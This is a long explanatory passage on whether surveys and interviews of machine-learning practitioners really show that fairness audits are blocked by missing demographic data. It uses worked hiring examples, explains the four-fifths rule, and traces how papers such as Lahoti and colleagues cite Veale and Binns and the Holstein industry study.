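# What surveys of machine-learning practitioners report about fairness work blocked by missing demographic data

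## Why checking a model for unfairness requires demographic data

Machine-learning systems, programs that learn patterns from past records, help organisations decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a visit from a social worker. These systems can treat groups of people differently even if nobody intended it. The usual way to find out is a fairness audit, which checks whether a system's results or errors differ between groups. Most audits need demographic data, such as records of each person's sex, age, race or disability. "Practitioner" here means anyone who builds, manages, buys or reviews machine-learning systems as part of their job. Since 2018, researchers have used interviews and questionnaires to ask practitioners versions of the same question, which is whether those who want to check for unfairness lack the data to do it.

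Bogen (2024) observes in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, that governments increasingly expect practitioners to look for bias in their own systems. Bogen adds that many public and private organisations still face or perceive barriers to doing so when demographic data is missing or incomplete.

### A worked example

Suppose an employer uses a model to screen 1,000 job applicants, and the model approves 455 of them for interview.

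| | Applicants | Approved | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 700 | 350 | 50% |
| Group B | 300 | 105 | 35% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 455 | 45.5% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable result. With rates of 50% for group A and 35% for group B, subtraction gives a gap of 15 percentage points. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) measures disparity this way and calls a gap of zero by its common name, "demographic parity". Division gives 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70, so people in group B get the favourable result at 70% of the rate for group A. Both calculations are easy for an auditor who knows everyone's group.

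Without the group column, the employer still knows that the model approved 45.5% of applicants, but not how approvals were split between the groups. The model might have approved 45.5% of each group, 455 people from A (65%) and nobody from B, or 155 people from A (22%) and all 300 from B. The employer can't use the other columns to tell which happened without assuming something about how they relate to group membership. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) makes the general point that with no demographic information and no assumptions, problems of algorithmic fairness are "largely intractable".

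### The four-fifths rule

Whether 0.70 is too low depends on the standard used. The customary standard in US employment is the four-fifths rule, part of the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. *Information on impact* (2010) reproduces the relevant section and is published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Under the rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Group B got 105 approvals and would have needed 120 to meet that threshold.

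The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. Under its guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. If 7 of 14 applicants from A and 2 of 6 from B are approved, the ratio of approval rates is 0.67, but one more approval for B would raise it to 1. With 1,000 applicants, chance is a poor explanation for the 15-point gap, which is more than four times its standard error.

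Falling below the line doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. A rule or model has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group, meaning one defined by a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. Under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, once a plaintiff shows disparate impact, the employer must prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The guidelines also tell employers to keep the records by race and sex that the calculation requires. If an employer has kept none, and a group is underrepresented in its workforce compared with the labour market, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

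In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then removed references to them from federal personnel regulations. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. That would remove the agency's standard, but disparate-impact liability under Title VII would remain because Congress wrote it into the statute.

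New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

### Comparing errors

*The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) divides group fairness metrics into those that use only a model's predictions and those that also use actual outcomes. Selection rates can be compared using predictions alone, but comparing error rates also requires the outcomes, because they show whether the predictions were correct.

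Suppose the employer later gives all 1,000 applicants a skills test, which 400 people in A and 150 in B pass. The model had approved 320 of these capable applicants in A and 90 in B, so it wrongly rejected 20% of them in A and 40% in B. Among applicants who failed the test, it approved 10% in both groups (30 of 300 in A and 15 of 150 in B). The specific problem is therefore that the model rejects capable applicants in B twice as often as those in A. Without group labels, the employer would see only that the model rejected 140 of 550 capable applicants, about a quarter.

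The two comparisons can also lead to different conclusions. If only 107 people in B had passed the test, a model with group A's error rates in both groups would still have approved about 105 of B's 300 applicants. The selection ratio would again be 0.70, but the error rates would be equal. Anyone debating whether the skills test was fair, or whether equal error rates are enough, would need the group column. They would also need test results for rejected applicants, which real employers seldom have.

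### Four ways to lack the data

When practitioners say that they have no demographic data, they may mean any of four things, and the remedies differ.

An organisation may never have collected demographic data. Sometimes the law is the reason: the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally restricted lenders' collection of this data to stop malicious decision-makers from using it. The organisation can start asking people for it, but that doesn't help check past decisions. It can also infer race from names and addresses, but *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) reports that this method tends to exaggerate disparities. New York's rules let auditors use test data when demographic information is missing, which shows how a tool treats the people in the test set but not how it treated the employer's own applicants. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*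 (2021) describes the missing attributes as a major challenge for both internal and external audits.

In other cases the data exists, but the team that needs it can't see it. A human resources department may hold equal-opportunity forms for all 1,000 applicants while the people who maintain the screening model have access to none of them. This separation is often deliberate, for good reasons. Under the US guidelines, employers should guard against improper use of these records, and Bogen lists access controls and separate teams among the ways to handle demographic data responsibly. Someone at the company could still fill in the table above from existing records. The modelling team needs either permission to use them or an arrangement under which the department runs the comparison and returns only the totals.

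A third possibility is that the organisation knows the make-up of areas, schools or branches but not the group of any individual. Suppose 400 applicants live in one postcode, North, and 600 in another, South. Group B makes up 40 of the applicants from North and 260 of those from South, and the rest are in group A. If the model approves 50% of A and 35% of B in both places, it approves 48.5% of applicants from North and 43.5% from South. The ratio between the two postcodes' approval rates is 0.90, which looks harmless because each postcode contains both groups, and this dilutes the gap between A and B.

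An analyst who knows the proportions can work backwards from those two figures to 50% and 35%, but only by assuming that each group's rate is the same in both postcodes. The figures are equally consistent with a model that treats A and B identically within each postcode but gives worse results in South, in which case the ratio between the groups is 0.96. Bogen makes a similar point about US zip codes, which correlate with race partly because of redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods. Bogen writes that comparing zip codes can be informative about a system but cannot directly answer whether it is biased against Black users.

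Some datasets have group labels for only some people. This is perhaps the most misleading case, because the audit still produces a number. Statisticians call the reason data are missing the missing-data mechanism. The 2025 paper on missing data treats both this mechanism and the simple techniques analysts use to handle gaps as influences on fairness results. Both matter when the missing item is the group label.

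If labels go missing purely by chance, the expected ratio stays at about 0.70, but the estimate gets noisier. With only a tenth of the labels left, the auditor has about 70 people from A and 30 from B. If the model approved exactly half of those 70, twelve approvals among the 30 would put the ratio at 0.80, and about a third of such samples would include twelve or more by chance alone. The missing labels can therefore flip the conclusion, but a larger sample would fix this.

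Collecting more data of the same kind does not help when people's willingness to disclose their group depends on the model's decision. Suppose 760 of the 1,000 applicants fill in an optional demographic form that arrives after the decision. In group A, 560 people answer, and the model approved 280 of them, or 50%, as before. In group B, approved applicants are more likely to answer, so the 200 who reply include 90 of the group's 105 approvals. The auditor calculates approval rates of 45% for group B and 50% for group A, a ratio of 0.90, so the model passes the four-fifths rule. Assigning everyone who did not answer to the larger group, a common quick fix, raises the ratio to 0.99. Both ratios come from the same model and decisions as in the first table.

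The auditor has one warning sign, because outcomes are recorded for everyone. The model approved 49% of the people who answered and 35% of the 240 who didn't, so those who left the question blank are clearly not a random sample of the applicants. If every unlabelled rejection belonged to B and every unlabelled approval to A, the ratio would be 0.45. If the assignments were reversed, it would be 1.57, and group A would be the disadvantaged one. Narrowing that range requires some knowledge of who leaves the form blank. New York's rules at least require the published audit to state how many people fall into the unknown category. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate* gives sexual orientation as a case where the problem is hard to avoid, because some people will reasonably decline to disclose it and an optional question will therefore produce a skewed sample.

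### Why deleting the sensitive column does not make a model fair

Removing race and sex from a model's data prevents the model from using them directly, which was the aim of the original credit law, but it leaves the rest of the data in place. Researchers use the term "fairness through unawareness" for the idea that a model can't discriminate by race or sex if it never sees them.

Suppose the employer's model simply approves anyone with five unbroken years of employment. If 350 people in A and 105 in B have such a record, the rule reproduces the first table exactly without using group membership. Unbroken employment acts as a proxy, an available variable that is roughly correlated with an unavailable one. Real models combine dozens of variables, each of which may be weakly correlated with group membership, so removing the obvious proxies doesn't guarantee fairness either. A model trained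 on past hiring decisions can also learn whatever pattern those decisions followed. The five-year rule might still be defensible if unbroken employment really does predict good work, but the employer won't know there is a disparity to justify until someone compares the groups.

Deleting gender from the data can even make a model less fair. Suppose career breaks are a weak predictor of later performance for women, who often take them to raise children, and a somewhat stronger one for men. A model that can't distinguish women from men will apply the same average penalty to everyone who has taken a break, and it will underrate capable women as a result.

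Much of the confusion comes from treating the decision to exclude demographic data from a model's inputs as a decision to delete it from the organisation's records. An employer can keep the group column out of the model and store it in a separate file for audits. If the employer deletes the column altogether, the five-year rule has the same effect as before, but the employer can no longer detect it.

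Some checks work without records about real people. Bogen describes one in which an auditor gives a résumé scanner fictional applications with names common in different communities and sees whether the scores change. This catches a model that reacts to names, but it would miss the five-year rule, because two fictional applicants with identical work histories would get the same result. Bogen argues that missing demographic records are not an insurmountable barrier to assessing a system. That seems right for many questions, but not for the ratio in the first table.

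### What interviews and questionnaires can establish

The data a fairness audit needs follows from how its measures are calculated. Whether practitioners have that data is an empirical question about their workplaces, and nearly all the direct evidence is what they told researchers.

Interviews can show that an obstacle exists and how it works. If a modeller at a bank says the legal department refused a request for ethnicity records, then, assuming the account is honest, this has happened in at least one bank. The interviewer can then ask who refused, on what ground, whether the records existed, and what the team did next. The answers help distinguish a company that never collected the data from one that restricts access to it. But interviews don't show how common the obstacle is. If 20 of 30 interviewees mention missing data, that two-thirds describes only those 30 conversations, and the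 interviewer may have pressed some people on the subject and never reached it with others.

Everyone who answers a questionnaire sees the same wording, so the results can show how common an answer is among respondents. Whether respondents resemble practitioners in general depends on how the researchers found them. Uniform wording can also hide detail, since a single tick-box marked "lack of demographic data" doesn't distinguish between the four situations.

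A survey percentage also depends on which respondents are counted, because many questionnaires use earlier answers to decide which later questions a person sees. Suppose 200 people reply, 80 say they have tried to audit a model, and only those 80 see the question about missing data. If 60 of them report missing data as a problem, that is 75% of the people who saw the question but 30% of everyone who replied. The other 120 may include people who never tried an audit because they knew they had no data.

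Both methods record what people believe about their own situation. A practitioner's report that the law forbids collecting ethnicity data is good evidence of why the team stopped, but much weaker evidence of what the law says.

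## Public-sector interviews from 2016 and later claims about public-sector evidence

*Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) reports late-2016 interviews with 27 people who built, managed or bought machine-learning systems for governments. The researchers knew of no earlier work on how fairness and related concerns are handled in real public-sector systems. The interviewees worked on tax, policing, justice, child protection and similar matters in five OECD countries. The researchers withheld the countries' names to protect the interviewees, but say that the United States was not among them.

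No government had a reliable list of such projects, and the registers that some central agencies shared matched poorly with the projects actually under way. The researchers therefore found interviewees through freedom of information requests, news databases, direct inquiries and snowball sampling, in which participants pass the invitation on to colleagues. They aimed for variety rather than a representative sample.

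Each person gave one interview of 40 to 60 minutes, with no fixed script. People described their job and their project, and the interviewer steered them towards fairness, accountability, effectiveness and robustness when the chance arose, or asked whether anything surprising had happened. If a topic is absent from an interview, that may only mean nobody raised it.

The interviewer also took notes instead of recording. Public bodies often forbid recordings of staff who aren't official spokespeople, and a recorder can make people guarded. The interviewer typed up the notes the same day and then destroyed the handwritten originals. This probably made the answers franker, but the quotations are only as exact as one person's notes, and nobody can check whether an interviewee mentioned missing data in passing.

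### Keeping protected characteristics out of models

Interviewees described no model that directly used a characteristic it was legally barred from using, and they were generally wary of using protected characteristics at all. Most of the detail comes from three people in tax and one in justice. An analytics lead at a national tax agency would not allow gender, age, ethnicity or sexual preference into a model, citing constitutional law. At another tax agency, forthcoming guidance on forbidden variables made no difference because the agency already complied.

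Some practitioners were stricter than the law required. A lead modeller in tax kept an informal list of variables to leave out, including age and location, although both were legal to use there. Tax fraud risk differed between cities, but the agency didn't usually want to investigate people on that basis. A lead modeller at a national justice ministry avoided home location because it was a proxy for social deprivation. The same modeller left race out of models that predict re-offending, even after a senior academic asked why the ministry wasn't using something so predictive.

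The justice modeller objected that the ministry wanted to predict offending but could only measure convictions. Suppose two racial groups of 1,000 former prisoners each include 200 people who offend again, and the courts convict half of those in the first group and three-quarters of those in the second. The records would show 100 reconvictions in the first group and 150 in the second. A model that uses race would estimate that people in the second group are one and a half times as likely to reoffend, when the true rates are equal. A fairness audit with perfect racial data would miss this error if it compared the model's predictions with the same conviction records.

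A police contractor handled worries about protected characteristics differently. It would build one model with the sensitive variables and one without, measure how much predictive power those variables added, and let the client decide. The contractor had built a model that scored gang members' risk around knife crime, and had cut 18,000 candidate variables to eight so that people could see how the model worked.

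The contractor must have had at least some of the sensitive variables to make that comparison. The tax modeller's informal list of variables to leave out suggests that the tax agency held them too, since there would otherwise be little reason to list them. The contractor's comparison shows the police how much accuracy they would lose by dropping the variables, but it isn't a fairness audit because it doesn't show whether either model wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than another. Veale and colleagues do not report whether any of these organisations kept demographic records in a separate file for that kind of audit.

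### Where missing data appears in the interview study

Veale and colleagues mention missing demographic data in their introduction, not in their reported findings. They criticise researchers for building fairness tools in isolation from the places that would use them, and give the example of research that assumes access to the characteristics whose influence it is trying to remove. Their source for this example is an earlier article by two of them, Veale and Binns, not the interviews.

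The interviewees also described problems that demographic data would not have fixed. A modeller in a regional police force had built a system to predict human trafficking. After a tip-off, officers had investigated car washes, which they had hardly looked into before. The trafficking records therefore came from car washes, and the model predicted more trafficking there. The same modeller had a road collision model that looked almost 100% accurate to senior managers because very few of its 40 million records involved a crash, but only one in five of its warnings was right. Another modeller's manager described that modeller as the single point of failure for the entire force.

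The 27 interviewees may have lacked some of the data they needed. Veale and colleagues chose to highlight matters that other researchers had seldom discussed, and two of them had already written about missing demographic data, so they may have left the topic out because it was not new.

Another possible explanation, and perhaps a better one, is how the practitioners handled fairness. Those quoted on discrimination mostly controlled what went into a model, which doesn't require group records. A team discovers that it can't compare results across groups only when it tries to. One tax analytics lead did believe that a fairness analysis could control bias in a model's outputs, but Veale and colleagues don't report whether the agency had run one, or with what data. In general, they found that practitioners noticed problems and dealt with them through meetings, advice and professional judgement,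 and that nobody had shown mathematically that any of these solutions worked.

### The claim that surveys had shown the need

Two years later, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) described the public-sector evidence much more firmly. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, they wrote that "recent surveys" of practitioners in the public sector and industry identify "addressing fairness without demographics" as a crucial open problem. Their argument relies partly on this claim, since they begin the next sentence with "Therefore" and ask how to train a fairer model without knowing anyone's group.

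For industry, they cite Holstein and colleagues' *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018). That paper does draw on practitioners, through 35 interviews and 267 questionnaire responses, and reports that demographic data is often available only at levels coarser than the individual. For the public sector, they cite Veale and Binns's *Fairer machine learning in the real world* (2017), which the interview study also cites in its introduction.

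According to its abstract, the article presents three possible ways to work without sensitive data. The abstract mentions no interviews or questionnaire. Veale and Binns write there that organisations "might not hold" the data for legal, institutional or commercial reasons. This is a plausible account of what can go wrong, but it doesn't show how many public bodies have the problem or how highly practitioners rank it.

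Lahoti and colleagues cite the article again in their review of related work, as research that relies on trusted third parties to hold protected data. This is a fair description of one of the article's proposals, and other researchers cite it in the same way. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), itself an interview study of practitioners, lists it among privacy and third-party methods. *Optimisation Strategies for Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) cites it as an example of methods that protect sensitive attributes from misuse while offering guidance to developers.

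Citing the interviews instead would not support Lahoti and colleagues' sentence, because Veale and colleagues do not report that any interviewee named fairness without demographics as a problem, let alone a crucial one. Lahoti and colleagues may have meant to cite the interviews, since the interview paper shares two authors with the paper they cited, and 27 public-sector interviews could loosely count as a survey.

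### What Veale and Binns proposed

The 2017 article is about organisations that lack demographic records, the know-how to deal with unfairness, or both. One of its proposals is a trusted third party, an outside body that stores the sensitive data and uses it on the organisation's behalf. The employer with 1,000 applicants would send the third party the applicants' identifiers and the model's decisions. The third party would match the identifiers to its own records and return only the ratio of approval rates, so the employer would never see anyone's group.

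*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a review of technical methods, describes two other versions of this. The third party can give the organisation general facts about the dataset to use when designing the model, for instance that race and zip code have a correlation of 0.8. Or the third party can hold all the variables and process the data to reduce bias and preserve anonymity before anyone trains a model on it.

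They also list several drawbacks. Some people don't trust third parties, the organisation can't verify or debug the demographic data, the legal and administrative costs are high, and every extra copy of the data must be secured. If people supply their data voluntarily, the method also needs a high response rate. This seems the most serious drawback for an audit, because rejected applicants may ignore an optional form even if it comes from an outside body instead of the employer, and the audit could still miss the disparity.

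Veale and Binns also suggest online platforms where organisations record and share what they have learned about fairness in particular settings. Privacy International's *Three approaches to mitigating hidden bias in machine learning* explains that such a platform could be fairly open, like Wikipedia, or have gatekeepers such as charities or regulators. A police force that had worked out why its trafficking model kept flagging car washes could warn others. The platform would help more with missing knowledge than with missing records, since nobody could calculate group B's approval rate from other people's experience. Veale and colleagues returned to the idea in 2018 and warned against expecting such communities to arise on their own in competitive or poorly funded fields.

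The remaining proposal is to look for suspicious patterns without group labels and then test only those. Unsupervised learning can sort people by similarity without predefined clusters. The article also suggests "pedagogically interpretable" algorithms, which generally means training a simple model to imitate a complicated one so that people can see roughly what the complicated one does.

If the employer's model in effect applied the five-year employment rule, a simple imitation of the model would probably reveal it, and the employer might then suspect that the rule disadvantages group B. To test this, the employer could ask 100 approved and 100 rejected applicants for their group. If everyone answered honestly, about 23 of the approved and 36 of the rejected would belong to B. Using the known totals of 455 approvals and 545 rejections, the employer would then estimate the ratio of approval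 rates at about 0.70, which is correct, after asking only a fifth of the applicants. But the difference between 23 and 36 is only about twice its standard error, so a sample this small could easily mislead. The employer also has to suspect the right group, and somebody still has to collect some demographic data.

### How later papers support the same claim

Islam, Chen and Cai (2024), in *Fairness without Demographics through Shared Latent Space-Based Debiasing*, write that the AI community widely acknowledges the paradox of having to ensure fairness while being unable to collect demographic data. They cite the same two sources as Lahoti and colleagues, Veale and Binns for the public sector and Holstein and colleagues for industry, but do not use the word "surveys". This makes the citation easier to defend, since Veale and Binns do acknowledge the problem, though a reader could still take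 it as evidence of what public bodies report.

The passage seems to be based on one by Lahoti and colleagues, whose method Islam and colleagues discuss as one of the closest to their own. Both passages cover data protection law, then US lending rules, and then cite the same two references. Both also have a footnote that misspells the initials of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) as "CFBP".

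Islam and colleagues also write, in the same paragraph, that Title VII prevents employers from asking about an applicant's gender and race. This seems to conflict with the 1978 federal guidelines, which tell employers to keep records by race and sex. The opening paragraphs of technical papers mostly serve to motivate a method, so they are a poor source on law or workplace practice.

Other technical papers make similar claims but cite different sources. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) presents a training method and tests it with most group labels removed. *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024) reviews methods for handling missing, noisy or private demographic data, much as Wang and colleagues do.

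| Paper | What it claims about demographic data | What it cites for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Lahoti and colleagues | Public-sector and industry practitioners see fairness without it as a crucial open problem | Veale and Binns; Holstein and colleagues |
| *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* | It may be partly unavailable in many real applications | Two technical papers |
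| Islam and colleagues | The AI community acknowledges the problem in the public sector and industry | Veale and Binns; Holstein and colleagues |
| Kenfack and colleagues | It is sometimes completely missing in real applications | Lahoti and colleagues |
| Wang and colleagues | Restrictions on it leave people without adequate tools against discrimination | A technical paper from 2022 |

The five sources may appear to offer more evidence than they do, because Kenfack and colleagues rely on Lahoti and colleagues, who rely on one study of industry practitioners and one article of proposals. None of these references leads to a study in which public-sector practitioners reported the problem.

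The word "survey" may have contributed to the claim, because computer scientists also use it to mean a literature review. Kenfack and colleagues write that existing surveys emphasise the need for methods that don't rely on demographic information, and the four they cite are all literature reviews. Their own table of earlier reviews marks three of those four as not covering missing demographics. A review can reasonably call for work it doesn't cover, but such a call is evidence of researchers' priorities, not of what happens in any workplace.

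To show that people sometimes withhold demographic information, Wang and colleagues write that only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta, citing a 2013 Pew Research Center report on teenagers and privacy. That figure is about what teenagers chose to share, so it doesn't show what data a team inside the company could use to audit a model.

### The problem can be real anyway

The problem Lahoti and colleagues describe may be real even though their reference for it is poor. Veale and Binns give sensible reasons why an organisation might lack demographic data, and Holstein and colleagues found a version of the problem in industry. The 2016 interviews aren't evidence against it, since nobody systematically asked the interviewees whether they had such data. Later studies that included public-sector practitioners asked about fairness work in general. Some agency in 2016 may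 well have wanted to compare its results by ethnicity and lacked the records to do so, but the references don't show that this happened or how common it was.

The gap in the evidence matters because the right technical fix depends on how the data is missing, and practitioners are the people who could say how. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* includes an experiment on a standard income dataset in which the researchers deleted 90% of the gender entries and estimated unfairness from the roughly 3,000 training records that still had them. Their method did better than the alternatives, which they suspect is because they had deleted the entries completely at random. An agency is in a different position if its clients leave the ethnicity question blank because they distrust the agency, or if it has never asked the question. Wang and colleagues criticize datasets in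 this field for often simulating missing information by deleting it, which may not reflect how information goes missing in practice.

They could also say whether they want what these methods offer. Lahoti and colleagues train two models against each other. A learner makes the predictions, and an adversary searches for regions of the data where the learner makes many errors. The adversary gives people in those regions more weight to push the learner to improve there. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and the adversary redistributes that total across the dataset. Neither model receives race or sex as an input. Because other variables correlate with group membership, the method is meant to pick up groups the model serves badly as regions of error.

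To test this, Lahoti and colleagues used three public datasets that record race and sex. They hid both from the models and used them only to score the results. They measured AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Compared with ordinary training, the score for the worst-served group rose from 0.867 to 0.881 on the income data and from 0.790 to 0.798 on data about law students. On COMPAS, a dataset about re-offending, it fell from 0.674 to 0.658, which they treat as no notable difference.

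They suspect that noisy and biased outcome records explain the poor result on COMPAS. The adversary gives more weight to people whose records don't match the learner's predictions, whether the error is in the prediction or the record. The justice modeller had a similar worry about convictions, so the method may perform poorly on the kind of data a justice ministry holds.

Lahoti and colleagues could tell which dataset their method did badly on only because they had the group labels. They acknowledge that such methods are difficult to evaluate in a real application without demographic data. A ministry that adopted the method because it had no racial data might get a fairer model, but it would have no direct way to check. Practitioners who complain of missing data might therefore prefer help obtaining it to a training method that doesn't need it.

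## A study of industry teams with 35 interviews and 267 questionnaires

Kenneth Holstein and four colleagues asked practitioners about missing demographic data as part of a broader study, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems: What Do Industry Practitioners Need?* Both the interviews and the questionnaire dealt largely with the help practitioners wanted. All five researchers had ties to Microsoft Research, which may have made it easier to reach people inside technology companies.

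### Whom the researchers interviewed and how

The first six interviews were half-hour conversations with product managers from six teams. According to the tutorial slides *Challenges of incorporating algorithmic 'fairness' into practice* (Holstein, Wallach and colleagues, 2019), all six teams belonged to one major technology company. The interviewers asked the managers whether their teams discussed "fairness", and defined the word only if a manager wanted a definition.

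The main round covered 29 people from 19 teams at 10 companies, bringing the total to 35 people and 25 teams. (Hanna Wallach's workshop abstract, also titled *Improving fairness in machine learning systems*, gives 19 teams for all 35 people, but 19 is the count for the main round alone.) The researchers searched for news stories about unfair machine-learning products and contacted members of the teams responsible. They also emailed contacts at more than 30 major companies and asked everyone to pass the invitation on.

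Many contacts declined to take part. Some feared that the press would learn which team or company had talked. Others worried about trade secrets, or distrusted researchers who had benefited from criticising companies in public. The research team promised anonymity and let interviewees review any quotation before publication.

Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that this recruitment may have produced unusually motivated interviewees, so they suggest reading many of their findings as barriers that people face even when they want to improve fairness. That seems right, and it makes the interviews a good source of evidence about missing demographic data. A team that the press has criticised has a reason to compare results between groups, and may find when it tries that it lacks the data to do so.

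Twelve of the 35 interviewees worked on language products such as speech recognition, translation and essay scoring, and seven on computer vision. The rest worked on tutoring software, recommender systems, chatbots, web search and general-purpose tools. One person in the recommender group worked on automated hiring, but the study had no category for lending or insurance.

This mix affects what "missing demographic data" means. Bogen distinguishes bias that affects real people from bias in how a system represents people. One team's image captioner often labelled female doctors as nurses. To detect this, the team needed a test set with enough pictures of female doctors, which it could assemble without knowing anything about its users. A company that scores job applicants or pupils' essays can't solve its problem that way, because the missing label describes a real person who isn't available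 to ask.

In the main round, interviewers went through each stage of a product's development and asked people to recall a fairness problem. They then asked what people would have wanted to know at the time from a "magical, all-knowing oracle", so that interviewees wouldn't limit themselves to requests they thought were feasible. Knowing what people wanted doesn't always explain what stopped the work, so the interviewers also asked how the team currently tried to answer each question. The researchers sorted the remarks from about 25 hours of recordings into themes, and report most of them with words such as "many" and "a few" instead of counts.

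### Schools, regions and coarse data

Many interviewees said their teams could collect demographic data only at a level coarser than the individual, if at all. For example, according to Holstein and colleagues, school or district policies and the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) typically prohibit companies that make software for American schools from collecting pupils' demographics.

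The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* explains that the act regulates how schools and education agencies that receive certain federal funding handle student records. Schools usually have demographic data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Student Privacy Primer* lists gender, race, ethnicity and socioeconomic status among the details that schools request or require at registration. But the people who maintain the model can't see these records. Baker, Hawn and Lee, in a chapter on algorithmic bias in education, recommend making sure that privacy requirements don't prevent developers from finding bias.

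A few interviewees said their teams had tried to audit products with coarse demographic data, such as figures for a region or an organisation. All of these teams soon gave up, citing a lack of time and resources. A member of an essay-scoring team called the task "a fairly intimidating research problem".

Some gaps in demographic data would have remained even with more staff. An interviewee who worked on tutoring software pointed out that a company may know a school's demographic make-up without knowing which pupils use the product. The users might be only the gifted pupils, or only those in remedial classes.

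Suppose an essay scorer passes 80% of pupils in group A and 60% in group B. Group B makes up 10% of one school and 60% of another. If all pupils use the product, the schools' pass rates are 78% and 68%. An analyst working backwards from these rates, as in the postcode example, would find the true gap of 20 points. Now suppose that in the second school only a gifted class uses the product, and group B makes up 20% of that class. The second school's pass rate becomes 76%. If the analyst still assumes that group B makes up 60% of the second school's users, the estimated gap is 4 points.

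Coarse data, such as school-level figures, could still help a team decide where to collect more data. A machine-learning engineer on the essay-scoring team wanted high-scoring essays by African American students, which were very rare in the team's data, and wished for a way to tell which schools to collect them from.

Researchers have since worked on the problem these teams abandoned. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity. The census shows how ethnicity varies by occupation. The method generates combinations of savings, occupation and ethnicity that fit both sources, calculates the ratio of approval rates for each combination, and reports the lowest, highest and average ratio.

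They tested this on 25,000 simulated cases with three yes-or-no variables, and the range always contained the true ratio. The average was off by only 0.01 across all the cases, but with a spread of plus or minus 0.41. That spread is about twice the distance between perfect equality (1) and the four-fifths threshold (0.8), so the average could easily put a particular model on the wrong side of the threshold.

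The range may also be too wide to be useful. In the earlier example of an employer whose applicants came from two postcodes, the postcode figures allow any number of approvals for group B from 0 to 300, the same range as without them. Coarse data narrows the range only when the groups are much more separated than in this example or the approval rates are more extreme. The method also assumes that the census describes the people the model will be used on, which is the same difficulty the tutoring interviewee raised.

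### The tool that guessed sex and ethnicity

Some teams had experimented with inferring people's demographics from other data. The data scientist in automated hiring described a dataset that contained only people's names and IP addresses, which give a rough location. The team cross-referenced the addresses with a database of names, then used a classifier to estimate the probability that someone with a given name in a given region had a certain gender or ethnicity. The team called this tool the "SETHtimator", short for sex and ethnicity estimator.

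The data scientist said it was "buggy", and the team decided against using it. More generally, interviewees worried that proxies could introduce biases, so a team would have to audit the proxies too. The same data scientist still thought an automatic tool with a trusted data source would be "super useful".

The worry about bias is justified. Suppose the employer uses a tool that guesses the right group for 80% of people in A and 80% in B, and that its mistakes are unrelated to who gets approved.

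| | Applicants | Approved | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A by the tool | 620 | 301 | 48.5% |
| Labelled B by the tool | 380 | 154 | 40.5% |

The measured ratio is 0.83, so the model passes the four-fifths rule, although the true ratio is 0.70. The mistakes mix the two groups and hide part of the gap. If the mistakes are related to approval, the measured ratio can be too high or too low. Wang and colleagues warn that a weak or incorrect proxy can make a model's bias look smaller or larger than it is.

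Reports differ on how common such tools are. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, also warn that inferred attributes introduce new sources of bias, but describe inference as "extremely common in practice" because it is immediately feasible. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, which has the same first author, reports that practitioners rarely deployed such methods and says this agrees with Holstein and colleagues. The hiring team's abandoned tool fits the second account better, but it is only one case.

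Interviewees often said that ideally they would have the real demographic data, so methods that avoid it seem to have been their second choice. They knew of proposals to encrypt the data so that a company could use it only for audits. But they expected that much of the difficulty would be convincing policymakers and others that the encryption was secure and that the benefits outweighed the risk of a leak. A couple of interviewees were interested in letting people such as hospital staff use what they know about patients to improve a system without sharing that information.

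In their passage on missing demographic data, Holstein and colleagues identify four interviewees by number, and these four worked on a narrow range of products. Three worked on educational products, two of them on the same essay-scoring team, and the fourth was the data scientist in hiring. Other people may have described the same problem without agreeing to be quoted, and the researchers do use the word "many". Still, the examples show much more about how the problem arises in education and hiring than in, say, speech recognition.

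### What 70% of 69% means

The researchers used the questionnaire to test how widely the interview themes applied. They emailed it to contacts at more than 40 companies, asked them to pass it on, and advertised it on social media and in online communities such as Kaggle's forums for data scientists. The response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. Of the 287 people who started, the researchers included the 267 who finished at least one section beyond the background questions.

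The questionnaire branched, so not every respondent saw every question. Holstein and colleagues report that 69% of respondents saw a question about tools for auditing fairness without individual-level demographics, and that 70% of those people said such tools would be at least "Very" useful, the second-highest point on a five-point scale.

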